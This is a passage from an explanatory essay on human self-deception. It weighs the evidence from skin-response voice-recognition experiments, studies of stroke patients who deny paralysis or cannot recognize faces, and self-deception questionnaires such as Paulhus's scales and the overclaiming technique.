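Sweating takes no conscious thought, unlike writing a will or refusing a bet. Suppose Ellen calmly says her biology quizzes went well, but her palms turn damp whenever anyone mentions the last one. She didn't decide to sweat and may not have noticed it, so her sweat might show something she couldn't report.

### What a skin response measures

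Skin conducts electricity better when its sweat glands are active, because sweat is salty. Researchers attach two electrodes to a person's fingers and measure how easily a weak current passes between them. The nerves that control the sweat glands belong to the system that prepares the body for action, so skin conductance briefly rises when something startles, worries or interests a person. This rise, called a skin conductance response, usually starts one to three seconds after its cause.

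People respond more strongly to things that matter to them. In *Behavioral and Physiological Measures in the Detection of Concealed Information*, Gronau, Ben-Shakhar and Cohen (2005) had people name the colors of words. Participants' skin responses to neutral words differed clearly from their responses to personal words, such as their own names, and to details of a simulated crime. Their reaction times differed only for the personal words.

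*Paying attention to my voice or yours*, a study of the brain's electrical activity, found stronger signs of attention when people heard their own voice than when they heard an unfamiliar one. If a person's skin responds more to her own voice than to other voices, her brain has probably registered some difference between them.

Researchers can't tell from the skin response alone what that difference means to Ellen. Her palms might sweat because she knows she failed the quiz, because she suspects it, or because she can't stand the classmate who brought it up. To narrow down the causes, researchers have to compare situations that differ in only one respect.

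### Me or not me

In the first of their two 1979 experiments, Gur and Sackeim had 60 undergraduates listen to recordings of themselves and of other people. Everyone on the recordings spoke the same words, as Sackeim explains in Radiolab's *Lying to Ourselves* (2014), so the students could recognize themselves only by voice. They identified each voice as "me or not me" while instruments measured their sweating, heart rate and blood pressure.

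Some students denied their own voice, some claimed another person's voice as theirs, and some made both mistakes. *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (Trivers, 2000) reports that the skin response generally matched the true speaker in either case. Skin conductance jumped when students denied their own voice, but not when they claimed someone else's. Gur and Sackeim concluded that students who gave the wrong answer had still identified the voice correctly "at some level of processing".

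Later accounts sometimes make this result sound more consistent than it was. In an encyclopedia entry, Gregg and Mahadevan (2014) describe the participants as always identifying themselves unconsciously. But Sackeim told Radiolab only that the body reacted "most often", and Trivers notes that students who made both kinds of mistake sometimes had the wrong skin response as well.

When the researchers interviewed the students afterwards, almost all of those who had denied their own voice also denied having made that mistake. Half of those who had claimed other people's voices as their own realized that they had sometimes been wrong. The deniers also had the strongest skin responses to every voice, including those of strangers. Trivers suggests that denial takes extra alertness, because a person has to catch an unwelcome fact quickly and keep it out of consciousness. But anxious students may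 sweat more and be less sure of what they hear. Anxiety could then explain why the deniers sweated so much overall, though not why they responded more to their own voices than to others.

In the second experiment, Gur and Sackeim tried to change which mistakes people made. Before the voice test, they gave another 60 undergraduates a task, arranging for some to succeed and the rest to fail. According to Gregg and Mahadevan, the task was a bogus examination. Students who had failed were more likely to deny that their own voice was theirs, and students who had succeeded were more likely to claim someone else's. Gur and Sackeim had predicted both results, on the theory that people who feel bad about themselves would rather not hear themselves on a recording.

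### Two beliefs or one doubt

Gur and Sackeim set four criteria for self-deception: a person holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. They concluded that some of the students' mistakes met all four.

The evidence is strongest on awareness, at least for the students who denied their own voice. These students stood by their wrong answer in the interview. The evidence is weaker for those who claimed other people's voices as their own, since half of them later knew that they had made such mistakes. They may have been guessing or showing off.

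The second experiment is good evidence that a motive affected the answers. Students who had failed made fewer false claims than those who had succeeded, whereas if failure had merely upset or distracted them, they should have made more mistakes of both kinds. But the motive may only have changed how sure students wanted to be before they said "me", without hiding any belief.

Suppose a student hears two recordings, one of her own voice and one of a stranger's. She feels 60% sure that the first is her and 45% sure that the second is. If she says "me" whenever she is more than 50% sure, she gets both right. After failing an exam, she might want to be 70% sure before saying "me", and so deny her own voice. After doing well, she might settle for 40%, and so claim the stranger's. Her confidence about each recording is the same in all three cases, and she is fully aware of it.

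It is harder to show that she holds two beliefs at the same time. A student might think, "That's me. No, it's too high." The first thought could make her sweat and the second could lead her to answer "not me". A skin response takes a second or more to begin, so it could easily appear as she answers, after she has abandoned the belief that caused it. She would then have held two beliefs in quick succession, like the husband Chan and Rowbottom describe, whose confidence in his wife rises and falls.

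A student who denied that the voice was hers may never have believed that it was. The students could answer only "me" or "not me". A student who is 40% sure that she is hearing herself should say "not me", but she may well sweat as she says it, because a voice that might be her own is more interesting than one that clearly isn't. She suspects that the voice is hers, but her credence is too low to count as belief by Mele's rule.

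Suspicion explains the denials better than it explains the false claims. A student who sincerely thought that a stranger's voice was probably her own should have responded to it as she did to her own. The lack of a response suggests that she was less convinced than she sounded. She would meet the first criterion only if she unconsciously believed that the voice was someone else's, and the only evidence of that belief is her lack of a skin response.

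A confidence rating after each recording would help to separate suspicion from hidden belief. If a student says she is 99% sure that a voice is not hers, and would bet on it at those odds, but her skin responds as it does to recordings she recognizes as her own, conscious doubt is a poor explanation. Her brain has registered something she can't report. Researchers argued for more than a decade about whether this amounts to a belief.

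### The acquaintance's voice

In 1983, the psychologists Douglas and Gibbins tried the experiment with the voices of people their participants knew. They got almost exactly the same results. People sometimes failed to identify an acquaintance's voice, but their skin responded to it.

This finding weakens Gur and Sackeim's argument in two ways. Few people have a strong motive to hide an acquaintance's voice from themselves, so what people say and how their skin responds can evidently differ without self-deception. The finding also suggests that the skin may be responding to any familiar voice. As Mele points out, a student could then believe that a voice is not hers while registering that it is familiar. These states are consistent, since most familiar voices belong to other people.

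Sackeim and Gur replied that this criticism contained a logical error and misrepresented their position. They said their case rested not only on the mismatch between words and skin responses but also on evidence that motives influenced the mistakes. This defense is reasonable, because a mismatch can have other causes in some cases and still come from self-deception in others. But it makes the argument depend mostly on the evidence about motives.

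Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, offered other explanations for that evidence too. They claimed only that the students' results did not require self-deception, not that they had ruled it out, which left the burden of proof with Sackeim and Gur. They were right about the first criterion, because a skin response that also occurs for acquaintances can't show that people secretly recognized themselves, even if failure makes them reluctant to do so.

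An experiment could combine the two sides' methods by making people fail at a task and then playing them their own voice and a friend's. If failure made them miss only their own voice, they would probably be avoiding themselves in particular. If they missed both more often, failure might have made them more cautious about recognizing anyone. Trivers asked in 2000 what would lead people to deny familiar voices other than their own. He recommended the subject to students, who would need only a tape recorder and a machine for measuring skin responses.

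### When a bodily response is evidence of belief

Mele's other objection would apply even if the skin responded only to the listener's own voice. He suggests that it may take less to set off a skin response than to form a belief, even an unconscious one. Pupils shrink in bright light whether or not the person believes anything about the light. A student's brain might likewise react to certain features of her voice without her forming even an unconscious belief that the voice is hers.

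Sackeim and Gur answered in 1997 that this criticism seemed to allow only what people say to count as evidence of what they believe. If so, no experiment could detect a belief that people are unaware of, because by definition they can't report it. They added that researchers had used bodily responses for decades to detect lies. Mele replied that he did not object to inferring beliefs from actions or bodily responses, only to the particular tests and inferences that Sackeim and Gur had used.

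Mele's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. In a laboratory study of lying, researchers can tell a participant what to conceal, so they know what she believes and can check whether her skin response accompanies that belief. Gur and Sackeim could make the same check when students correctly recognized their own voices. But when students said "not me", the researchers had to assume that the response still accompanied the belief, even though the most obvious sign of the belief was missing.

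An unconscious belief should have effects beyond a skin response, because beliefs combine with other beliefs. A student who believed at some level that she was hearing herself might use other things she knows about herself. Researchers could ask her to guess the month in which each speaker was born. If she named her own birth month more often for recordings of herself that she had denied were hers than for recordings of strangers, that would be much more like believing than sweating is. Familiarity alone wouldn't produce this result, because a friend's voice would suggest the friend's birth month.

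Sackeim and Gur also asked how anyone could turn away from threatening information without first recognizing it as threatening. Gregg and Mahadevan suggest an answer by analogy with junk mail. People often throw away an envelope unopened because they can guess enough about its contents from its glossy, generic look. Similarly, a person may have an unpleasant suspicion and drop it before working out what it implies. A student could notice something uncomfortable about a voice, sweat a little and move on. Her sweating would show that she had noticed the discomfort, but not that she had recognized the voice as her own.

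None of this proves that the students lacked hidden beliefs. Dennis Krebs, J'Anne Ward and Tim Racine, commenting on Mele's paper, pointed out that a case of self-deception may involve contradictory beliefs even if a simpler process could have produced it. But they agreed with Mele that nobody had yet shown that this kind of self-deception occurs.

### Lying, uncertainty and sweat

Skin responses are also a problem for Trivers's theory that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others. Liars may give themselves away with shifty eyes, croaky voices and sweaty palms, and Trivers argues that people who don't know they are lying avoid these signs. But if Gur and Sackeim were right, a hidden true belief still makes people sweat. Mele concluded that people would be better deceivers if they didn't hold the true belief at all, even unconsciously.

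According to Trivers's theory, self-deceived people should sweat less than liars. If they also keep some trace of the truth, they might sweat more than people who are being honest. In *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues (2026) reported a pattern like this in 32 students aged 19 to 32 in Italy.

The students went through 20 rounds. In each round, they solved four logic puzzles and rated their own performance as among the best or among the worst. A computer then told them that they were certainly among the best, probably among the best, probably among the worst or certainly among the worst. It chose the message at random. Finally, a woman posing as an expert in lie detection asked them three questions, ending with "Do you believe you are among the best?" The researchers had instructed the students to answer "yes" every time and to try to convince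 her, saying that this would improve their chances of winning a prize.

Romano Cappi and colleagues classed a "yes" as the truth after the message "certainly among the best" and as a lie after "certainly among the worst". They combined the two "probably" messages into a single uncertainty condition. Using only rounds in which students had rated themselves among the best, they compared the size of the skin responses to the final question and how convincing the students thought they had been, on a scale from 0 to 100.

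| Comparison | Size of skin response | Self-rated persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Lying compared with truth | 44% larger (β = 0.365, p = 0.001) | 10.5 points lower (p = 0.002) |
| Lying compared with uncertainty | 24% larger (β = 0.213, p = 0.029) | 6.0 points lower (p = 0.033) |
| Uncertainty compared with truth | 16% larger (β = 0.152, p = 0.037) | 4.5 points lower (p = 0.033) |

Here β is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two responses, and p is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if there were really none. The overall effect on skin responses was significant (F(2, 258) = 6.44, p = 0.002). The differences that involve uncertainty are only just significant, and they come from a small study that was not preregistered. Because the analysis left out rounds with no measurable skin response, only 21 students contributed data on lying, compared with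 28 on uncertainty and 29 on truth. Recordings of the muscles used in smiling and frowning showed no clear difference between any two conditions.

Even the comparison between lying and truth is hard to interpret. A student who rates herself among the best and then reads that she is certainly among the worst could sweat from the unpleasant surprise alone. Two control questions came between the message and the final question, and the students' skin responses to those did not differ significantly. This makes lingering upset a less likely explanation, though the final question would have reminded them of the bad news. Some students may also have trusted their own judgment over the computer's, in which case their "lie" was what they really thought.

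Romano Cappi and colleagues offer two explanations for the responses under uncertainty. The students may have been telling a "partial lie", unable to be fully honest or fully deceptive. Or they may have deceived themselves, and so not been fully aware that they were partly lying. In the paper, the researchers present both explanations as speculation and call their findings a preliminary step. They were less guarded with a reporter for PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self deception*, and described self-deception as the phenomenon they had investigated.

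They also argue that the results fit Gur and Sackeim's four criteria. On their account, the two contradictory beliefs are the students' good opinion of their own performance and the computer's uncertain message. They say the students were unaware of one belief because they ignored the message, and that the prize was their motive.

This does not work. A student can believe that she did well while accepting that she may be wrong. If the message said that she was probably among the best, it was consistent with her belief. Nothing shows that she was unaware of a message she had just read on a screen. The prize gave her a reason to convince the expert, but she could do that without convincing herself.

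A more basic problem is that Romano Cappi's students were instructed to say "yes", so they would have said it whatever they believed. Gur and Sackeim's students chose their own answers, which were therefore at least some evidence of what they believed. To find out whether uncertain messages lead people to deceive themselves, researchers would have to let people answer freely, reward accuracy, and see whether they were more confident than the messages justified.

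Ordinary uncertainty explains the middle result well. With the average response when telling the truth set at 100, the response was about 144 when lying and 116 under uncertainty, a little over a third of the way from truth to lying. If people sweat in proportion to how likely they think it is that they are saying something false, the students thought there was a little over a one in three chance that they were not among the best. That is a sensible estimate for people who thought they had done well and had received vague messages, some good and some bad.

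If this is the whole explanation, students should have sweated more after reading that they were "probably among the worst" than after reading that they were "probably among the best". Romano Cappi and colleagues found no significant difference, though they tested so few students that they could easily have missed one. Self-deception doesn't explain this result any better, because students who read that they were probably among the best had little bad news to hide from themselves.

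## Patients who deny paralysis or cannot recognize faces

The students who denied their own voices may have been unsure what they heard, and a few may have been lying. Some people with brain damage make denials whose sincerity is much harder to doubt. A stroke on one side of the brain can paralyze the opposite side of the body (hemiplegia). Some patients then say that nothing is wrong with them, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. They declare that they can grasp objects, walk or climb stairs, according to Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*. When they try and fail, they may say that they succeeded.

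Denying paralysis would be a hopeless lie, because a request to move the arm would expose it. A patient who wanted to hide a paralyzed arm would find an excuse not to try, but many of these patients try willingly. Their denial also tends to fade without anyone exposing it. Antoniello and Gottesman, in *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, examined 29 patients in New York, typically about a day after their strokes. Of the 22 they saw again within a week, 15 admitted that they were paralyzed.

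### Tasks for one hand or two

V. S. Ramachandran (1995), in *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome*, let patients choose between a two-handed task and a one-handed task. Someone who knew that her left arm was paralyzed should choose the one-handed task. The patients chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials. They failed repeatedly but showed no frustration and did not learn to choose differently. Ramachandran concluded that they had no hidden knowledge of their paralysis.

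Choosing a task takes conscious thought, though, as circling amounts of money did for Harold Camping's followers. A patient might choose according to her conscious belief and still show some knowledge of her paralysis in how she does the task. Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, gave 30 patients with right-brain damage tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. Patients who denied their weakness tended to start as if both hands worked, but patients' statements about their arms did not always match their actions. Antoniello and Gottesman put the share who showed hidden knowledge in that study at 25%.

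Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, measured where 12 patients put their good right hand when they lifted large objects, such as a tray with six glasses on it. A person can lift a tray by its ends with two hands, but has to hold it near the middle with one. The patients said they would use both hands, but five gripped the objects, on average, between 25% and 40% of the way along from the right-hand end. Two gripped every object at the very end. The other five moved toward the middle only for a long rod or an umbrella, perhaps because its length drew their attention to the left.

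The patients said how many hands they would use just before they reached for the objects, so they probably did not change their minds in between. One of the 12 also showed the opposite mismatch. He acknowledged nearly all of his paralysis in an interview, but when he had to lift something, he said he could use both hands and reached for it as if he could. Like the untested people at risk of Huntington disease, he acted as if he were healthier than he had said in the interview.

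Antoniello and Gottesman asked patients to grab the examiner's hand with their left hand. Seven of the 29 used their right hand to drag the limp left one toward the examiner, or to pull the examiner's hand over to it, while denying that the left arm was weak.

These movements suit a paralyzed arm so well that the patients must have had some information about the paralysis. It is less clear that they had a hidden belief. A grip near the middle works whether or not the left hand does, so a patient who only suspected the hand might fail could choose that grip to be safe. Moro's patients were also about 75 days past their strokes on average, long enough to pick up one-handed habits without knowing why.

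Antoniello and Gottesman's patients had less time to form habits, but they may have been reacting to what had just happened. After trying to grab the examiner's hand, 13 of the 29 acknowledged that their left hand had not moved. A patient who notices this can fetch the left hand with the right without concluding that the left is paralyzed, just as someone may pull harder on a drawer that hasn't opened without concluding that it is locked. Antoniello and Gottesman cite an earlier suggestion that many patients notice such failures but don't add them to their lasting knowledge of their bodies.

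### Reaction times to words about paralysis

Nardone and colleagues (2007) looked for hidden knowledge by measuring how quickly patients reacted to targets while distracting words appeared. According to *Implicit Selective Attention*, threatening words related to paralysis slowed the reactions of patients who denied their paralysis, but neutral words did not. Patients who admitted their paralysis reacted faster when the threatening words appeared.

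Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested seven patients who denied their paralysis and seven who admitted it. The patients had to avoid finishing sentences with the first word that came to mind. Compared with the other group, the deniers took longer over sentences about disability than over other unpleasant sentences. Yet they said the disability sentences had nothing to do with them. Six of the seven deniers showed this pattern individually. The seventh had more damage to the outer layer of the brain, mostly toward the front.

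The delays show that disability is a charged subject for these patients. They may know at some level that they are disabled, or they may be reacting to doctors and relatives who keep telling them so. A woman falsely accused of theft might also stumble over sentences about stealing, though she knows she took nothing. The patients who admitted their paralysis presumably heard about it just as often, but they weren't disputing it with anyone.

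### Cold water in the ear

Cold water in the ear canal stimulates the balance organs, which can briefly change how a patient perceives the space around her. When Ramachandran tried this with a patient known as BM, she said she was paralyzed and had been for several days. He described this as the return of a "repressed" memory.

This seems to contradict his conclusion that patients have no hidden knowledge. Both claims could be right if BM had stored the information but it did not influence her choices until the water made it available, like a forgotten test result that someone can recover when paid to try. Alternatively, BM may have worked out the answer. Once she could tell that her arm was paralyzed, she only had to remember that people had been asking her about it for days.

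Researchers have reported similar recoveries in other patients. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* describes G.B., a man whose denial doctors scored from 0 to 3. A patient scores 3 if he won't admit his paralysis even after a doctor demonstrates it, and 0 if he mentions it when asked in general terms what is wrong. G.B.'s score fell from 3 to 0 after the cold water, and the improvement lasted two days.

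Many patients who deny paralysis also have spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. Cold water can reduce neglect too, so it might reduce denial simply by helping patients notice the paralyzed arm. However, Beschin, Cocchini and colleagues (2012), in *Anosognosia and neglect respond differently to the same treatments*, found that the two problems can improve separately. They tried three other treatments on five patients. After one that uses moving visual patterns, one woman's denial fell from 94 to 14 on a scale of 100, then rose to 100 within two days. Her neglect did not change. Two other patients noticed more on the neglected side but denied their paralysis as much as before.

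### Motive or faulty monitoring

Weinstein and Kahn proposed that patients deny paralysis to protect themselves from distress. They asked relatives and close associates what the patients had been like before their illness and, according to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, found that the deniers had more often coped with problems by denying them. This is suggestive, but the relatives and associates may have remembered the patients differently after watching them deny that an arm was paralyzed.

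An experiment that Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran published in 1996 also seems to support the idea that patients have a motive for denying paralysis. As Beccherle and colleagues describe it, a doctor told a patient that an injection, which was only salt water, would temporarily paralyze his left arm. Afterwards the patient, who had denied being paralyzed, said that his arm "seemed to want to do nothing". An injection in his good arm did not convince him that it was paralyzed. Perhaps he could acknowledge the paralysis once he had a harmless explanation for it. But the doctor had also told him to expect paralysis, and that alone may have made him notice that his arm didn't move.

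Discover's *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* gives a common objection to the idea that denial protects patients from the truth, which is that only patients with right-brain strokes seem to need this protection. But left-brain strokes often impair language, so interviews can miss denial in these patients. When researchers used drawings of everyday actions instead, 40% of 33 patients with left-brain damage showed signs of denial, which weakens the objection.

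Two other findings are harder to explain by motive alone. In Moro's study, four patients overestimated only their own abilities, as someone who wanted to be well might. But seven others also overestimated the abilities of a paralyzed patient sitting in a wheelchair in front of them, whose health gave them much less to fear. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) found in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* that patients became more aware of their paralysis after researchers told them they were doing badly on a task, though praise had no effect. Emotion apparently affects awareness, but if denial simply protected patients from distress, criticism should have given them more reason to deny their paralysis.

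The main alternative explanation is that the stroke has damaged the brain's monitoring of movement. *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, 2010) reviews this account. When a healthy person decides to raise an arm, the brain predicts how the movement will feel and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. If the comparison fails, the patient may be aware only of the prediction, and so feel that the arm has gone up.

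In a 2012 study, Garbarini and colleagues asked patients with one paralyzed hand to draw lines with the good hand while drawing circles with the paralyzed one. In patients who denied their paralysis, the paralyzed hand did not move, but the lines came out as ovals, as they would if both hands were moving. Their brains were apparently still planning the circles. Patients who acknowledged their paralysis did not show this effect.

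Faulty monitoring doesn't explain everything either. Only nine of Antoniello and Gottesman's 29 patients said they had reached the examiner with the left hand, so most did not seem to feel a movement that hadn't happened. Four of the 15 patients who had come to admit their paralysis still claimed to have moved the arm. A patient who wrongly feels her arm rise could still believe the doctors who tell her it hasn't.

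Beccherle and colleagues report general agreement that the condition results from damage to a network of brain areas, and that its causes and symptoms vary between patients. Researchers still disagree about the role of motive. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) describes a current model that combines the two explanations, in which the comparison fails and emotion may then make the truth harder to accept. This seems more plausible than motive alone. Moro's study included 12 equally paralyzed patients who had never denied their paralysis. They too had good reason to wish it weren't true, so a wish is evidently not enough to cause denial.

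### Faces that patients cannot recognize

People with prosopagnosia have lost the ability to recognize faces, including those of their relatives and sometimes their own. They can still recognize people by voice or name, and they often learn to rely on clothes. They would benefit from knowing who is in front of them, so there is little reason to suspect a lie or a psychological defense when they say they don't recognize a face.

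Healthy people's skin responds more strongly to famous faces than to strangers' faces, and most strongly to the faces of people they love, according to *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome*. Bauer (1984) and Tranel and Damasio (1985) found that some prosopagnosia patients' skin also responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar faces, though the patients did not consciously recognize the familiar ones.

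The finding has held up, but only for some patients. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* (2024) still presents it as established, and describes evidence that doesn't rely on skin responses. When researchers asked patients to learn which name went with which face, the patients learned true pairs faster than false ones. This is more informative than a skin response because a vague sense of familiarity would not help a patient match a face with the right name. The brain must have kept some connection between that face and that person. The birth-month test suggested for the voice experiments would look for the same kind of connection.

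*Unconscious knowledge* describes a possible explanation in which the injury damages one route from the eyes to memory but spares another that leads to areas involved in emotion. It also cites the reverse pattern in patients with damage to the lower front of the brain, who recognize faces without the usual skin response. A missing response is therefore weak evidence that someone has failed to recognize a face, or perhaps a voice. This further weakens the claim that students who mistook a stranger's voice for their own secretly knew it was not theirs.

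### From patients to healthy people

Daniel Schacter (1990), in *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness*, discussed hidden knowledge and anosognosia together as disturbances of awareness. Patients with these disturbances show that information can affect how a person sweats, learns or lifts a tray even when she can't report it. So nobody can dismiss Ellen's supposed hidden knowledge of her grades by saying that the mind doesn't work that way.

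The patients give less support to the dual-belief view, which requires two contradictory beliefs. When a man with prosopagnosia sees his wife, he normally says he doesn't know who she is, which is different from believing she is someone else. Patients who deny paralysis do seem to believe something false, but when they grip a tray near the middle, they may be acting only on a habit or a suspicion.

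Ellen also has no brain damage. The patients' injuries can explain why they can't report information that guides their movements or makes them sweat. Anyone who thinks Ellen secretly knows her grades has to explain what keeps the knowledge from her, and the usual explanation is that she doesn't want to know. Prosopagnosia provides no evidence that not wanting to know something can have this effect, because the patients want to recognize people. Anosognosia might, but researchers still disagree about whether motive plays any part in it.

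## Questionnaires that measure self-deception

If Ellen doesn't know her biology grades because she doesn't want to, she may treat other unwelcome facts the same way. Psychologists have written questionnaires to find people with this habit. The questionnaires are much cheaper than measuring sweat or selling insurance, but they measure a general tendency, and someone who has it may still be right about her grades.

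### Thoughts that everyone is supposed to have

In the 1970s, Sackeim and Gur wrote the Self-Deception Questionnaire, which they also used in their voice-recognition research. It contains questions about thoughts and feelings that are embarrassing but, they assumed, nearly universal, such as having hated a parent or enjoyed a bowel movement. They reasoned that someone who flatly denies many of these is probably deceiving herself.

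The psychologist Delroy Paulhus later wrote a very similar set of 20 statements, reproduced in UBC's *Self-Deceptive Denial (SDD)*. People rate each one from 1 (not true) to 7 (very true). They get a point for answering 6 or 7 to statements like "I have never felt joy over someone else's failure", and 1 or 2 to statements like "I must admit that revenge can be sweet".

Some of these thoughts are clearly not universal. The list includes wanting to kill someone, wanting to rape or be raped, and feeling good about a death in the news. It also includes thinking about sex whenever one sees an attractive person of the opposite sex, which a gay man can truthfully deny. When Paulhus's students were told to answer honestly, men scored 4.9 out of 20 on average and women scored 6.9. Either typical students were deceiving themselves about a quarter to a third of the list, or many students had never had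 these thoughts.

Lying also raises the score. Among students told to play up their good points, men averaged 8.5 and women 7.9. Someone with a high score may therefore know that she enjoys revenge and be lying about it.

Even a very common thought can make a poor test of self-deception. Suppose 90% of people have felt like smashing something, and 5% of those people sincerely deny it. The other 10% have never felt this way and say so. Out of 1,000 people, 45 deniers are deceiving themselves and 100 are right, so a denial is more likely to be true than false. If 99% of people had felt this way, about five in six deniers would be deceiving themselves. To interpret the questionnaire, researchers would need to know how common each thought is, and they can't find out just by asking, because self-deceivers would give the wrong answer.

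### Inflated self-descriptions

Paulhus's best-known questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has 40 statements and two scales (UBC Sauder, *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)*). One scale measures self-deceptive enhancement, described as "honest but overly positive responding" (Hart, Ritchie and colleagues, *The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding Short Form (BIDR-16)*). The other measures impression management, a deliberate effort to look good to others, with statements such as "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke". Paulhus's denial statements once formed a third scale, which researchers dropped because its scores correlated with impression management scores (Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, 2025, *Self-deception Beyond Speculation*).

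The enhancement scale also depends on an assumption about what is true of everyone. Nobody is completely rational, and everyone regrets a decision at some point, so a person who strongly claims otherwise must think too well of herself. Here is how Ellen might score on four of its 20 statements:

| Statement | Ellen's rating | Rating after reversal | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am a completely rational person | 7 | 7 | 1 |
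| I never regret my decisions | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| My first impressions of people are usually right | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| I would find it hard to give up some bad habits | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The last statement is unflattering, so the scorer subtracts Ellen's rating from 8. Only a 6 or 7 earns a point, which gives her 3 out of 4. Some researchers add up the ratings instead, as in *Less Illusion of a Just World in People with Formally Diagnosed Autism*. Ellen would then have 24 out of 28. A classmate with a 5 on every statement after reversal would have 20, but would get no points under Paulhus's method.

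Paulhus had some evidence that the two scales measure different things. *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984) reported that scores on impression management scales rose the most when people's answers were public instead of anonymous. But a high score doesn't mean that someone is lying. Some people who say they never laugh at dirty jokes are presumably telling the truth. If high scores did indicate lying, correcting personality questionnaires for them should bring people's descriptions of themselves closer to other people's descriptions of them. *Self-deception and failure to modulate responses despite accruing evidence of error* (Peterson, DeYoung and colleagues, 2003) cites several studies in which the correction moved the two further apart.

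Paulhus and Oliver John later divided these scales instead by whether people exaggerate their abilities or their virtue. They thought that people could sincerely exaggerate either.

### What high scorers do

Peterson and colleagues tested whether high scorers ignore signs that they are making a mistake. In their first study, 13-year-old boys played a computer card game, starting with 50 cents and winning or losing 5 cents on each card. Nine of the first ten cards won, eight of the next ten, and so on down to none of the last ten. The boys could stop whenever they liked and keep their money. A boy who stopped about halfway would leave with around $1.50, but one who played all 100 cards would lose everything.

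The 28 boys classed as high in self-deception played more cards and won less than the other 143, and more of them played to the end. Peterson and colleagues found the same pattern in 42 male Harvard students. However, they had classified the boys with a questionnaire that the psychologist Hans Eysenck designed to catch liars. They gave Paulhus's questionnaire only to the Harvard students, who also took Eysenck's. Among the boys, the highest scorers performed differently from everyone else, but scores had no significant relation to performance across the whole range.

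A boy who kept playing could see his losses on the screen and still expect his luck to turn, so he didn't need to hide them from himself. Peterson and colleagues think self-deceivers ignore a twinge of unease and never find out what caused it. A person can feel that unease without knowing the truth. In their earlier research, students with high enhancement scores took longer to identify a picture that broke the expected pattern, though their first emotional reaction to it seemed as strong as anyone else's.

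Enhancement scores don't predict every kind of behavior that looks like self-deception. Von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin, in *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, gave students tedious sums on a computer. They told the students that a software fault would reveal the answer unless they pressed the space bar in time, and that nobody would know if the answer appeared. For ten sums, students had ten seconds to press it. For another ten they had one second, so a student who let the answer appear could tell herself she had been too slow.

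In the third experiment by von Hippel and colleagues, with 143 students, the answer appeared on an average of 2.4 sums in the slow set and 3.6 in the fast set. The students could have pressed the bar in time. When being late made the sum harder instead of revealing the answer, they missed the one-second limit on an average of only 0.8 sums in ten. Enhancement scores did not predict how often students let the answers appear, either in this experiment or in an earlier one with 52 students. The questionnaire may not detect this kind of excuse-making. But the researchers never asked the students whether they had waited on purpose, so some may have been cheating knowingly.

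High scorers also tend to report less anxiety and unhappiness. A 2019 meta-analysis by Michael Dufner and colleagues linked self-enhancement in general to better personal adjustment. High scorers may really be happier, or they may exaggerate their good moods as well as their good judgment. Some may also be right to rate themselves highly, since a good judge of character should agree that her first impressions are usually right.

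### Claiming to know things that don't exist

To separate bias from justified confidence, researchers need questions with known answers. In 2003, Paulhus and colleagues published the overclaiming technique, in which people rate how familiar they are with a list of names, events and terms. The researchers made up about a fifth of the items, such as "ultra-lipid" and "plates of parallax", so anyone who claims to be familiar with an invented item is mistaken or lying.

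Let h be the share of real items a person claims to know and f the share of invented ones. A simple version of the scoring is

accuracy = h − f and bias = (h + f) / 2

If Ellen claims to know 80% of the real biology terms and 40% of the invented ones, her accuracy is 0.4 and her bias is 0.6. A classmate who claims 60% and 20% has the same accuracy but a bias of 0.4. Both tell real terms from invented ones equally well, but Ellen is more likely to say she knows a term.

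She may claim to know "ultra-lipid" because she has heard of lipids and the term sounds familiar, not because she wants to look clever. In 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning found that people who had just taken an easy geography quiz claimed to know more nonexistent places than people who had taken a hard one. The easy quiz had apparently made them feel like experts. In 2020, Benjamin Goecke and colleagues reported that neither the personality trait of honesty and humility nor skill at faking predicted overclaiming in 298 people. They concluded that overclaiming was something other than self-enhancement.

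Overclaiming is clearer evidence of error than a claim to be rational, but it gives no sign of hidden knowledge. When Ellen claims to know what an ultra-lipid is, the only fact she could be hiding from herself is that she has never heard of one.

### From a trait to a particular fact

Suppose Ellen gets a high enhancement score. If Paulhus is right about what the scale measures, she believes her flattering account of herself. That makes it somewhat less likely that she is lying about biology, but it doesn't suggest that she knows the truth. Von Hippel and colleagues explain that Paulhus, unlike Sackeim and Gur, did not define self-deception as involving a hidden true belief.

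Suppose high scores are twice as common among people who deceive themselves as among liars, whether or not the self-deceivers have hidden knowledge. Ellen's high score then favors self-deception over lying by 2 to 1, but it doesn't help decide whether she has a hidden belief or only a biased one. Her score is also the same for every denial she makes, so it would be no different if she correctly said that she is passing chemistry too.

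### Doing well with the answers in view

Experiments with answer keys come closer than questionnaires do to testing whether people know a particular fact they deny. In Chance, Norton and colleagues' *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception* (2011), students took a test, some with an answer key that let them cheat, and then predicted their scores on a test where they couldn't cheat.

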